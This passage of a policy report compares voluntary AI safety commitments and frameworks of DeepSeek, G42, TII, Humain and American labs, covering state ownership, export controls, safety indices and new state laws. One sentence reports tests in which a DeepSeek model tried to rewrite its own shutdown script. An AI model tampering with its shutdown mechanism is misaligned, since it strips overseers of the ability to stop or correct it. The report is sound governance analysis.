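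DeepSeek's policy requires the people who evaluate a model to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. That protects the testers from some pressure, but the final decision belongs to a committee that includes the teams whose product is awaiting release. National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, notes that DeepSeek calls the policy an "internal framework". No regulator or independent auditor has a reported role in it.

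Outsiders will find it hard to check the most important decisions. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that it has to keep a written record but does not commit to publishing the full analysis behind an L3 release. An observer who suspected that the company had stretched its safety margin would therefore have no fixed limit to compare it with.

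DeepSeek did make one promise that is easy to check. The model card for each future release, which describes the model to users, must state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish the model. Its next major model will show whether it keeps that promise. Liu doubts that companies will strictly follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### The state's stake in DeepSeek

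The Chinese state owns roughly 5% of DeepSeek and bought nearly all of that stake in the second half of 2026. The company had never raised money from outside investors before that year, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls it.

The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) cites figures from The Information, an American publication, on how much of each funding round came from state investors. The last column below is an estimate based on those figures, the reported valuations and the company register.

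| Funding round in 2026 | Total raised | Share of the money from the state | State's approximate stake after both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, completed in June | 51 billion yuan | 2% | 0.3% |
| Second, registered in November | 105.5 billion yuan | 27% | 4.7% |

Investors in the second round put their money into a holding partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to Guo Wenqing (2026) on a Hangzhou news site. If 27% of that money came from the state, the state's share of DeepSeek through the partnership is about 4.7% (27% of 17.265%). The first round valued the company at about 330 billion yuan, so the state's 1 billion yuan bought about 0.3%, which the second round then diluted slightly.

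The list of partners supports this estimate. Yang Xiaoxiao (2026) reports in STAR Market Daily that the state-owned telephone company China Mobile and the state-backed broker CITIC Securities each hold 7.65% of the partnership, a fund linked to the insurer China Life holds 4.78%, and China Telecom holds 2.87%. These four alone hold about 23% of the partnership, or 4% of DeepSeek. China Mobile and a subsidiary of China Telecom also signed the Chinese safety commitments, so two state-owned groups are in a position to ask DeepSeek about promises they have made themselves.

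DeepSeek's investors have few formal ways to demand an answer. Second-round investors have no votes, and the national AI fund is the only first-round investor that has any. Huxiu (2026), a business site, reports that the fund's votes concern computing power, but adds that DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms. Huxiu also reports that Liang owned 84.29% of the company after the first round. Liang also controls the managing partner of both holding partnerships, according to Liu Xiaojie (2026).

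State bodies evidently wanted a share of DeepSeek more than DeepSeek needed their money. Yang reports that investors who asked for better terms were mostly told there was no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through the partnership.

Graylin nonetheless described the company as "partially state-owned" after his visit in July, when the state's stake was well under 1%. He was right that the state held shares, but his point about the company's valuation is better. He argues that DeepSeek has no conventional business model, and that its valuation depends partly on a belief that the state will support its national champion. Officials have far more influence over DeepSeek through the required registration of its chatbot, and the export licensing that could soon follow, than through a non-voting 5% stake.

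In a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes their distribution as a Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make the world dependent on them. Laboratory leaders, however, told Graylin that they published weights mainly for commercial reasons and felt no government pressure to stop. Both accounts can be true, since a government can support a practice that companies would have chosen anyway.

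### Why DeepSeek published its policy

The Chinese commitments are one possible reason for DeepSeek's policy. The policy makes specific much of what DeepSeek promised in 2024, such as risk baselines and tests before release. But DeepSeek waited almost two years, and the policy goes well beyond those promises, especially on stopping a release. Press accounts of the policy do not mention the commitments. The commitments may have made the company more ready to adopt a policy, but they don't explain why it did so in December 2026.

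European law explains more of the policy's content. "Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, lists four: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's list is almost the same but omits radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the code, developers should also consider a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, and leave a safety margin. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that five American companies had already updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

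DeepSeek could have found nearly all of its list in a Chinese document, so this resemblance does not prove that it wrote the policy for EU regulators. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy refers to the red-line categories in the framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which has covered cyberattacks, biological threats, manipulation and loss of control since 2025. ChinaTechNews also warns that, even with the policy, organisations subject to the AI Act may have to test downloaded weights themselves before using them in high-risk applications.

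China's proposed export controls suggest a more local motive for DeepSeek's policy. Graylin cites reports from July 2026 that officials had met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The October proposal exempts access to hosted models. DeepSeek's policy makes a similar distinction, since the company might keep an L3 model's weights private while still offering the model as a hosted service. By screening its own weights, DeepSeek could hope to persuade officials that stricter controls were unnecessary. The similarity is some evidence of this motive, but any developer worried about misuse would also consider releasing weights riskier than offering hosted access. No official or DeepSeek employee has publicly linked the policy to the export controls.

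DeepSeek also has reasons to look responsible to foreign customers and future shareholders. Graylin found that Chinese labs earned little from text services at home and depended increasingly on revenue from abroad. The House committee's report gave American companies new reasons to worry about Chinese models. But it came out on 20 November, less than two weeks before the policy, which left little time to design a system of tiers and set up a committee in response. DeepSeek had begun preparing for a stock market listing earlier, appointing a chief financial officer in September. It reportedly plans to apply for a listing in Shanghai around the end of 2026, with CITIC Securities handling the preparations. A published risk policy would help with the listing, but a company trying only to impress investors would hardly need to threaten to withhold its best product.

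The models' growing capabilities best explain the timing. DeepSeek begins its own account with the rapid improvement in models and the growing evidence that they could cause systemic harm. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. That finding came too late to have prompted the policy, though DeepSeek's researchers may well have seen similar behaviour earlier. The difference between the two rates illustrates why the company tests open weights without filters.

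Other developers became more cautious in the same months. Zhipu staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August, ByteDance set up a new safety department by October, and MiniMax restricted M4 in December. Moonshot is the most useful comparison because it signed neither the Chinese commitments nor the Seoul ones. Concordia AI reported in late October that Moonshot had also curbed the ability of its Kimi models to assist cyberattacks. Moonshot thus took much the same step as companies that had signed, at about the time Chinese models became good enough at hacking to worry their developers.

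## State-backed AI companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the state or its ruling family owns, funds or chairs the leading AI developers, buys their services and sets the rules they work under. By comparison, the Chinese state owns about 5% of DeepSeek. Two Emirati organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), signed the Seoul Commitments, but only G42 published the safety framework it had promised. The clearest changes in G42's conduct came from separate assurances it gave to obtain American chips and investment.

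### Who controls G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

G42 is an AI and cloud computing company founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018. Its chairman, the national security adviser Sheikh Tahnoon, is a brother of the Emirati president. Its shareholders include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, as well as Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake. In March 2025 the Abu Dhabi government hired Microsoft and G42's subsidiary Core42 to build a cloud system for its public services.

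The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a government research institute best known for its Falcon family of open-weight language models. It belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, which funds it.

Abu Dhabi set up the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in January 2024 to make AI policy. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it, and its members include G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and Faisal Al Bannai, who runs the research council above TII. An official who wanted to penalise G42 or TII for breaking its Seoul commitment would have to confront council members.

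### What G42's framework covers

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 5 February 2025, according to G42's *Publications*, a few days before the Paris summit at which it was due. METR and another nonprofit, SaferAI, advised on it. The framework sets thresholds for two dangerous capabilities:

- **Biological threats:** the model enables someone with only introductory experience in biology to develop a weapon, or helps to design new and much more damaging ones.
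- **Offensive cybersecurity:** the model automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote the framework at length. It works as follows:

1. G42 runs preliminary tests, mostly on public benchmarks in biology and hacking.
2. If these cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it tests the model in more depth. Testers fine-tune the model, give it tools and try to overcome its refusals, so that they don't underestimate it. They may test Arabic or Hindi models in those languages.
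3. A model that reaches a threshold needs "level 2" safeguards. These include real-time filtering of harmful requests, a gradual release that starts with trusted users, and tight control over who can reach the weights.
4. If G42 cannot protect the weights well enough, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. If it cannot prevent misuse well enough, it must restrict deployment.

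The last step is a stopping rule, which the Chinese AI Safety Commitments lack. The rule is weaker than the Seoul text on deployment, however, because a "restricted" model could still go to selected customers. The thresholds are also vague. The framework names the benchmarks but not the scores that would cause concern, so two honest testers could reach different conclusions from the same results.

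Most G42 models would probably never reach the in-depth tests. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is also below it. This comparison is sounder than DeepSeek's, which depends on what rivals have released and not on whether those models are safe. It saves a small developer from repeating expensive work. But it assumes that benchmarks measure the danger, and that assumption is least certain for specialised biological models. G42 has reason to care about those models because its affiliate M42 runs the Emirati national genome programme. In its framework, G42 calls developing safeguards for biological design tools "critical" but leaves most of that work for later.

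The framework leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that automates AI research. Stelling and colleagues found no adequate explanation for this. G42 says it may add thresholds for large-scale manipulation and for systems that make critical decisions unsupervised in fields such as healthcare or defence, but in its press release it listed "autonomous decision-making risks" among the dangers for which the framework already had clear thresholds.

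Both existing thresholds concern what a criminal, a terrorist or a foreign attacker might do with a model, and neither limits its use by the Emirati government, which is an owner and customer.

### Who decides and who checks

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board reviews risk assessments and investigates possible violations. Its four founding members were all company officers: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board proposes changes to the framework, and G42's executive leadership approves them. Employees can report violations anonymously.

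In the framework, G42 also promises to commission an external audit of its compliance and an external review of the framework itself every year. It will seek outside advice on particular tests and safeguards only "as deemed appropriate". At least every six months, the governance board and executives, but not the public, will receive detailed test reports on G42's most advanced models.

These promises helped G42's framework come third of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. It scored 24%, behind Anthropic's with 34% and OpenAI's with 33%, and above the median of 18%. It did best on governance, partly because G42 was the only company with a dedicated risk committee of managers. Of the four areas assessed, it did worst on identifying risks, with 17%. It also had almost no safeguards against loss of control. However, Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI, which had helped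 to write G42's framework, as the paper discloses. The scores are also based on what a company says it will do, whether or not it does it.

Evidence of what G42 did is much harder to find. In October 2025, G42 published the kind of report it had promised, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which includes an entry on the framework. But the company's list of publications in February 2026, a year after the framework came out, included no external audit. G42 may have commissioned one without publishing it.

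The Emirati government may know more than the public, because G42 promised to give it "more detailed information", as the Seoul text encourages. But G42's chairman is also the government's national security adviser, so the government is poorly placed to check the company independently.

G42 also uses the framework to sell its services. A partnership announcement that Mid-East.Info carried cites the framework and the company's participation in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration as signs of G42's leadership. Only governments signed that declaration, so the announcement credits G42 with a commitment that the Emirati state made.

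### No known effect on a release

Neither G42 nor TII is known to have delayed, restricted or cancelled a model because of a safety test. For G42, this is weak evidence of bad faith, because its models have been well behind the frontier. K2 Think, a reasoning model it released with an Abu Dhabi university in September 2025, had 32 billion parameters and was built on a Chinese Qwen model. G42's framework requires no special security for a model with minimal dangerous capabilities and allows the company to publish the weights, so G42 could have followed it fully without holding back any model.

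TII has no such defence for missing the deadline. Stelling and colleagues list it among the Seoul signatories that had not published a framework, and METR's December 2025 count doesn't include it either. TII could argue that its recent Falcon models are too small to count as frontier models, but it could easily have published a short document explaining that position. Its largest model, Falcon 180B, came out in September 2023, before TII signed, and its releases in the following years were much smaller.

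The government that funds TII could have told it to publish a framework at any time, but evidently did not consider it important enough. G42 had the same government behind it and met the deadline, most likely because it needed to reassure foreigners. In January 2025, three weeks before G42 published its framework, the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on the number of advanced chips that countries including the Emirates could buy. Microsoft's stake in G42 and G42's larger compliance staff may also explain part of the difference.

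### What G42 promised for chips and investment

American officials had worried for years that G42's links with China could give Chinese companies access to American technology. The company used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese firms, including ByteDance. Under pressure from Washington, G42 said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware. By early 2024 it had also given up its Chinese investments.

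Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments in an agreement that Microsoft called binding and the first of its kind. Smith later told Reuters that if G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, which would keep the dispute out of Emirati courts.

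The companies have not published the agreement. Public descriptions mention responsible AI as well as security, but outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement requires any test for dangerous capabilities. The known terms mostly concern who can access the technology.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

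| | G42's safety framework | G42's assurances to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Help with biological weapons and cyberattacks | Chinese equipment and investments, diversion of chips, security |
| Promised to | The public | Microsoft and the American and Emirati governments |
| Who can check | G42's managers, auditors it hires and the Emirati government | Microsoft and the US Commerce Department |
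| What G42 could lose | Reputation | Money, chips and American partners |
| Known effect | None on a release | G42 replaced Chinese equipment and gave up Chinese investments |

The second bargain is much closer to a contract. Each side had something the other wanted, and the party checking on G42 did not answer to Abu Dhabi. In effect, a foreign government provided the threat of sanctions, or "shadow of hierarchy", that G42's own government could not credibly make. G42 had a strong reason to comply because scaling up AI would have been very difficult without American chips.

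Even so, outsiders could not easily judge whether G42 had complied. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the fund that had held G42's Chinese investments. If so, G42 kept its promise as a company, but the ruling family's wider business network remained exposed to China. A pledge by one state-linked company may have little effect if the state can move the activity to another.

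### When the supplier relaxes its terms

In July 2026 the United States gave up part of its leverage. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that G42 and Core42 no longer needed licences for AI chips and servers. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that the Emirati government could also get a wide range of technology without a licence, including equipment for oil and gas production.

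The Commerce Department's stated reasons were mainly about the alliance: Emirati help against Iran, trade between the two countries, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. G42's security record may have helped persuade officials, but Freifeld's account of their reasons doesn't mention the company's safety framework.

The same rule said the department would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about possible national security risks. Whether or not the payment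 influenced anyone, relying on a foreign supplier reliably constrains these companies only while the supplier's government wants to enforce the terms.

The US government can still withdraw the privileges. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The bureau says it may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, restrict imports from them or blacklist the companies involved.

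The published US terms for supplying chips concern China, so they give G42 a strong reason to keep Chinese customers away from its chips but no reason to test whether its own models could help someone make a weapon. The United States could make such testing a condition too, since it has already shown that it can change companies' behaviour by offering chips.

### Emirati principles without a general AI law

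The Emirates have favoured official guidance over binding AI law and codes written by industry. Dubai published ethics principles in 2019, along with a self-assessment tool for organisations. In 2024 the federal government issued a Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence. Its 12 principles include safety, privacy, transparency and human oversight. The charter sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no penalties.

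By the end of 2025 the Emirates had no general AI law, only binding rules on narrower subjects such as personal data and cybercrime. Dubai's financial free zone, which has its own legal system, went further in 2023 by adopting rules for autonomous systems that process personal data.

Omar Al Olama, who became the world's first minister for AI in 2017, has warned against regulating too early. He says the Middle East overregulated the printing press and lost centuries of progress as a result. He bases this warning on the harm regulation can do, not on the success of voluntary commitments. He also made the argument before the Seoul Commitments existed, so neither they nor G42's framework can have caused the government's preference for light regulation.

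### Saudi Arabia's ethics principles

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) combines even more roles. It writes guidance on AI, enforces the data protection law and runs digital services for the government. It also developed ALLaM, the country's main Arabic language model.

SDAIA issued its AI Ethics Principles in 2023 after a public consultation. The seven principles concern fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. They apply to public bodies, companies and non-profits that develop or use AI in the kingdom.

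The text also sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. Systems with little or no risk face no restrictions. High-risk systems should undergo assessments before and after they are deployed. Systems that pose an unacceptable risk, for example by exploiting children, are "not allowed", but the principles carry no penalties of their own, so SDAIA would need another law to punish a company that ignored them.

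Instead, SDAIA lets organisations register voluntarily, assess themselves and earn a badge that reflects how far they have adopted the principles. As in Russia's ethics code, organisations are also supposed to make named staff responsible for AI ethics. A badge may help a company win customers, especially in a country where the government buys so much technology. But it mostly rewards general management practices. The principles contain no test of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and no condition under which a developer must hold back a model.

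### Humain and its chairman

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, models and AI services. He chairs Humain and its owner, the Public Investment Fund, as well as the board of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA). In October 2025 the state oil company, Aramco, agreed on terms to buy a significant minority stake in Humain. Humain also took over the language model ALLaM, so SDAIA's principles now apply to a model that SDAIA itself created.

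In August 2025 Humain released a chatbot based on ALLaM, which it promoted as fluent in Arabic dialects and respectful of Islamic culture. It is unclear whether Humain has registered under SDAIA's scheme, or whether anyone outside the company assessed the chatbot against the principles before launch. Humain did not exist when companies signed the Seoul Commitments, and METR's list of published frameworks includes none from Saudi Arabia.

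As with G42, the more credible outside check on Humain comes from the US government. The July 2026 exemption covered the Emirates but not Saudi Arabia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) reports that the November rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which has long included Saudi Arabia. Humain therefore probably still needs American permission for chips that G42 can buy without it. The main conditions on that permission concern security and reporting, so they are no more likely than G42's to influence what Humain tests its models for.

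Saudi Arabia had no general AI law by the end of 2025 either. The data protection law, which became fully enforceable in September 2024, lets SDAIA seek fines of up to 5 million riyals, about $1.3 million. In April 2025 the communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under foreign law. The draft is meant to attract investment and would not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

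SDAIA presents its principles as guidance that supports innovation and works alongside existing law, not as a replacement for an AI statute. Neither government is known to have been planning strict rules for its own developers, so the idea that voluntary promises shield companies from regulation does not fit either country well. Both governments wanted national AI companies to grow quickly, and they wrote or welcomed texts that did not hinder that growth.

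## How American companies kept their voluntary commitments

American AI developers have missed deadlines, left promises unfulfilled and rewritten promises that became inconvenient. Most have no government owner, so their record helps to show how far state ties explain similar failures in China, Russia and the Gulf. The leading American developers did better than Chinese ones on most published measures, largely because they disclosed more. Outsiders also had more ways to find out when American developers failed to keep a commitment.

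### Scoring the White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies, most of them American, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, protect unreleased weights from theft, reward people who report flaws, and tell the public what their models can and cannot do.

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses external red teams. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

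The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Scores varied even more between promises than between companies:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 of 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
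| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Red-team for every risk the commitments name | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |

Companies did best on the commitments that also helped them sell their products. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on reporting capabilities to market forces, since a developer wants customers to know what its model can do.

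Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, and eleven of the sixteen earned no points for it. This is a serious gap because stolen weights, like open ones, run without the developer's filters. The paper gives the average score for weight protection as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports.

The study's main limitation is that it scores only public disclosure. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it scored zero, even though companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments. Secrecy about security is also partly justified, since a detailed account could help an attacker.

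Other features of the scoring inflate the companies' results. Fourteen of the sixteen got full marks for labelling generated audio and images, but eight of those passed automatically because they made no models that produce either. The study also can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. Because it covers no Chinese developers, its 53% average is not comparable with the 3.6% of Chinese models that had published safety results.

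### Twelve frameworks from twenty Seoul signatories

The Seoul Commitments allow a more direct comparison because companies from several countries promised to publish a safety framework by the same date, February 2025. A civil-society tracker of the promises appeared after the deadline, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework. Zhang and colleagues counted eight that had failed to, but the more detailed list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that two of the eight published something. IBM summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. The other six have published nothing comparable.

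| Home of signatories | Signed | Published a full framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada, France and South Korea | 4 | 2 | Mistral, Samsung |

The difference between American and Chinese signatories is large, but three Chinese companies are too few to prove much. Inflection and the French developer Mistral, both private companies in democracies, ignored the deadline as completely as Zhipu did.

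Publishing a framework was also easier than keeping the promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, but none in those of Cohere, Magic and Nvidia.

### American and Chinese grades side by side

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares American and Chinese developers on the same scale. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. A panel of seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, gave letter grades from A to F against fixed standards. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas, four of which appear here.

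| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | B- | B | B- |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | C | C+ | C | C- | C |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Zhipu (China) | D- | F | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | D | F | F |
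| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F | F |

OpenAI's grade is C+ in the index's text but C in its tables. OpenAI's score of 2.28 out of 4.3 is just under the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

The five American companies average 1.78 on that scale, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But Anthropic and xAI, both American, differ by about twice as much as those averages do, so a company's nationality is a poor predictor of its grade.

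The Chinese companies do relatively well on current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba score higher than both Meta and xAI. Grades in this area depend more than those in other areas on safety test results and reported incidents, and less on what companies write about themselves. The Chinese companies' low overall grades are therefore partly due to how little they disclose. But their grades for current harms may be too high if incidents in China are less likely to reach the press.

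The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies say. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to answer its questionnaire. To make the comparison fairer, the institute gave the panel a summary of Chinese rules, since a Chinese company may follow official standards instead of writing its own policy. The grades predate DeepSeek's risk policy and the more cautious releases by Zhipu and MiniMax.

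### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions tied each level of dangerous capability to the safeguards that would keep risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The third version, released on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

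According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic cited a collective action problem. If one developer stops alone, its rivals may carry on, so it loses ground without making the world much safer. Under the new version, Anthropic will only consider pausing, and its decision depends partly on what competitors do. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step is alarming enough to stop development.

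The argument has some merit, but Anthropic faced much the same competition when it made the original promise. The policy had always allowed revisions, so the company broke no rule by changing it. Writing about a May 2025 revision, Rost had already pointed out that no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. One member of its panel said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

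Anthropic still set itself goals and met at least one early. In February 2026 it promised to develop, by January 2027, an internal method that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as well as its outside bug hunters could. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, though the company judged the result itself.

Anthropic also went on to slow down voluntarily. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A promise to pause is therefore an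 unreliable guide to whether a company will pause.

### Three states turn frameworks into legal duties

While companies were loosening their promises, American states were making some of them enforceable:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines reach $1 million.
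- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect in January 2027. It is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report, and fines for repeat violations reach $3 million.
- **Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect in January 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws fill some gaps that voluntary promises left. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. California law now requires it to do so.

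Under SB 53, developers still write their own frameworks and choose their own thresholds, so the law punishes them for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones. A company can also keep its legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its duties under Californian and European law but still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the law may not cover everything in that policy.

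Not every company welcomed the change. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI opposed SB 53 and reversed its position on the Illinois legislation within a month. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding state laws generally takes an act of Congress.

### How outsiders find out

Much of what the public knows about broken promises in the United States came from outside the companies' own reports. In 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven White House signatories what they had done in the year since signing. Six replied, and the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the possible role of the company's AI in a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children.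 He said that he did not know how the military had used the system, but that a human had made the final decision and the use therefore did not violate the company's red lines. The interview showed that a developer may know little about whether a government customer respects its limits.

Courts can investigate further because they can compel a company to hand over internal documents. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI removed safeguards from ChatGPT over time. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, but the Future of Life Institute cites a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety.

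Staff are a less dependable source. In 2024 senior safety researchers left OpenAI and the company dissolved a team working on how to control future AI, but Rost notes that these events triggered no accountability mechanism. Only two of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company.

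These channels are weaker in the other countries, though not all are missing:

| Channel | China | Russia | Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Business media report on companies' policies and sometimes doubt them | Business media covered the fight over the AI law | Most scrutiny of G42 has come from abroad |
| Courts | Users can sue but usually have to prove fault | The 2026 law leaves most liability to existing law and later rules | Microsoft can take G42 to arbitration in London |
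| Staff | No legal framework protects AI safety whistleblowers | Signatories' ethics officers answer to a commission run by signatories | G42 accepts anonymous reports, but its own managers investigate |
| Outside evaluators | Concordia AI and foreign testers examine open models | The planned official tests concern values | SaferAI, which advised G42, scored its framework |

No lawsuit or staff disclosure is known to have exposed a broken AI safety promise in any of these places. Chinese developers are more open in one respect, since foreign researchers can test their open-weight models without permission, though usually only after release.

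### Washington moves closer to the developers

The American government is also becoming more involved with the companies whose promises it might judge. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models before release, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes:

1. National security agencies, working with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, develop a classified benchmark of hacking abilities.
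2. They use it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers of those models may give the government up to 30 days' access before release, so that it can assess the danger.

This gives officials a better look at unreleased models than any public promise has. But the public can't see the benchmark, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the order. The arrangement therefore resembles the anonymous tests that China's CAICT runs, in which the government learns more about a model than its users do.

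Voluntary testing also looks less voluntary when the government can restrict a product by other means, because a developer that fears such a restriction has good reason to offer early access. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, days after its release. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) calls this a "White House shutdown".

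CAISI's independence is in doubt too. The White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the military. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Still, it could publicly refuse its own government and stay in business, which no developer in China, Russia or the Gulf is known to have done.

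### Which failures come from state ties

Several failures in the earlier cases are common to voluntary promises in general. American companies also signed vague texts, set their own thresholds, and were better at keeping promises that helped sales than ones that only cost money. They rewrote promises when competition made them harder to keep. Inflection and Mistral missed the Seoul deadline as well, so state ties are not needed to explain why Zhipu missed it.

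State ties matter more for what happens after a developer breaks a commitment. California can fine Anthropic without losing money as a shareholder or embarrassing its own officials, while Abu Dhabi would have to penalise an institute it funds. Such conflicts of interest are growing in Washington, but American states, courts and journalists can act without the White House's approval.

State-linked companies also make promises that serve the government directly. Chinese internet companies pledged to protect social stability, and signatories of the Russian ethics code accepted "national priorities". The White House and Seoul commitments include no similar promises.

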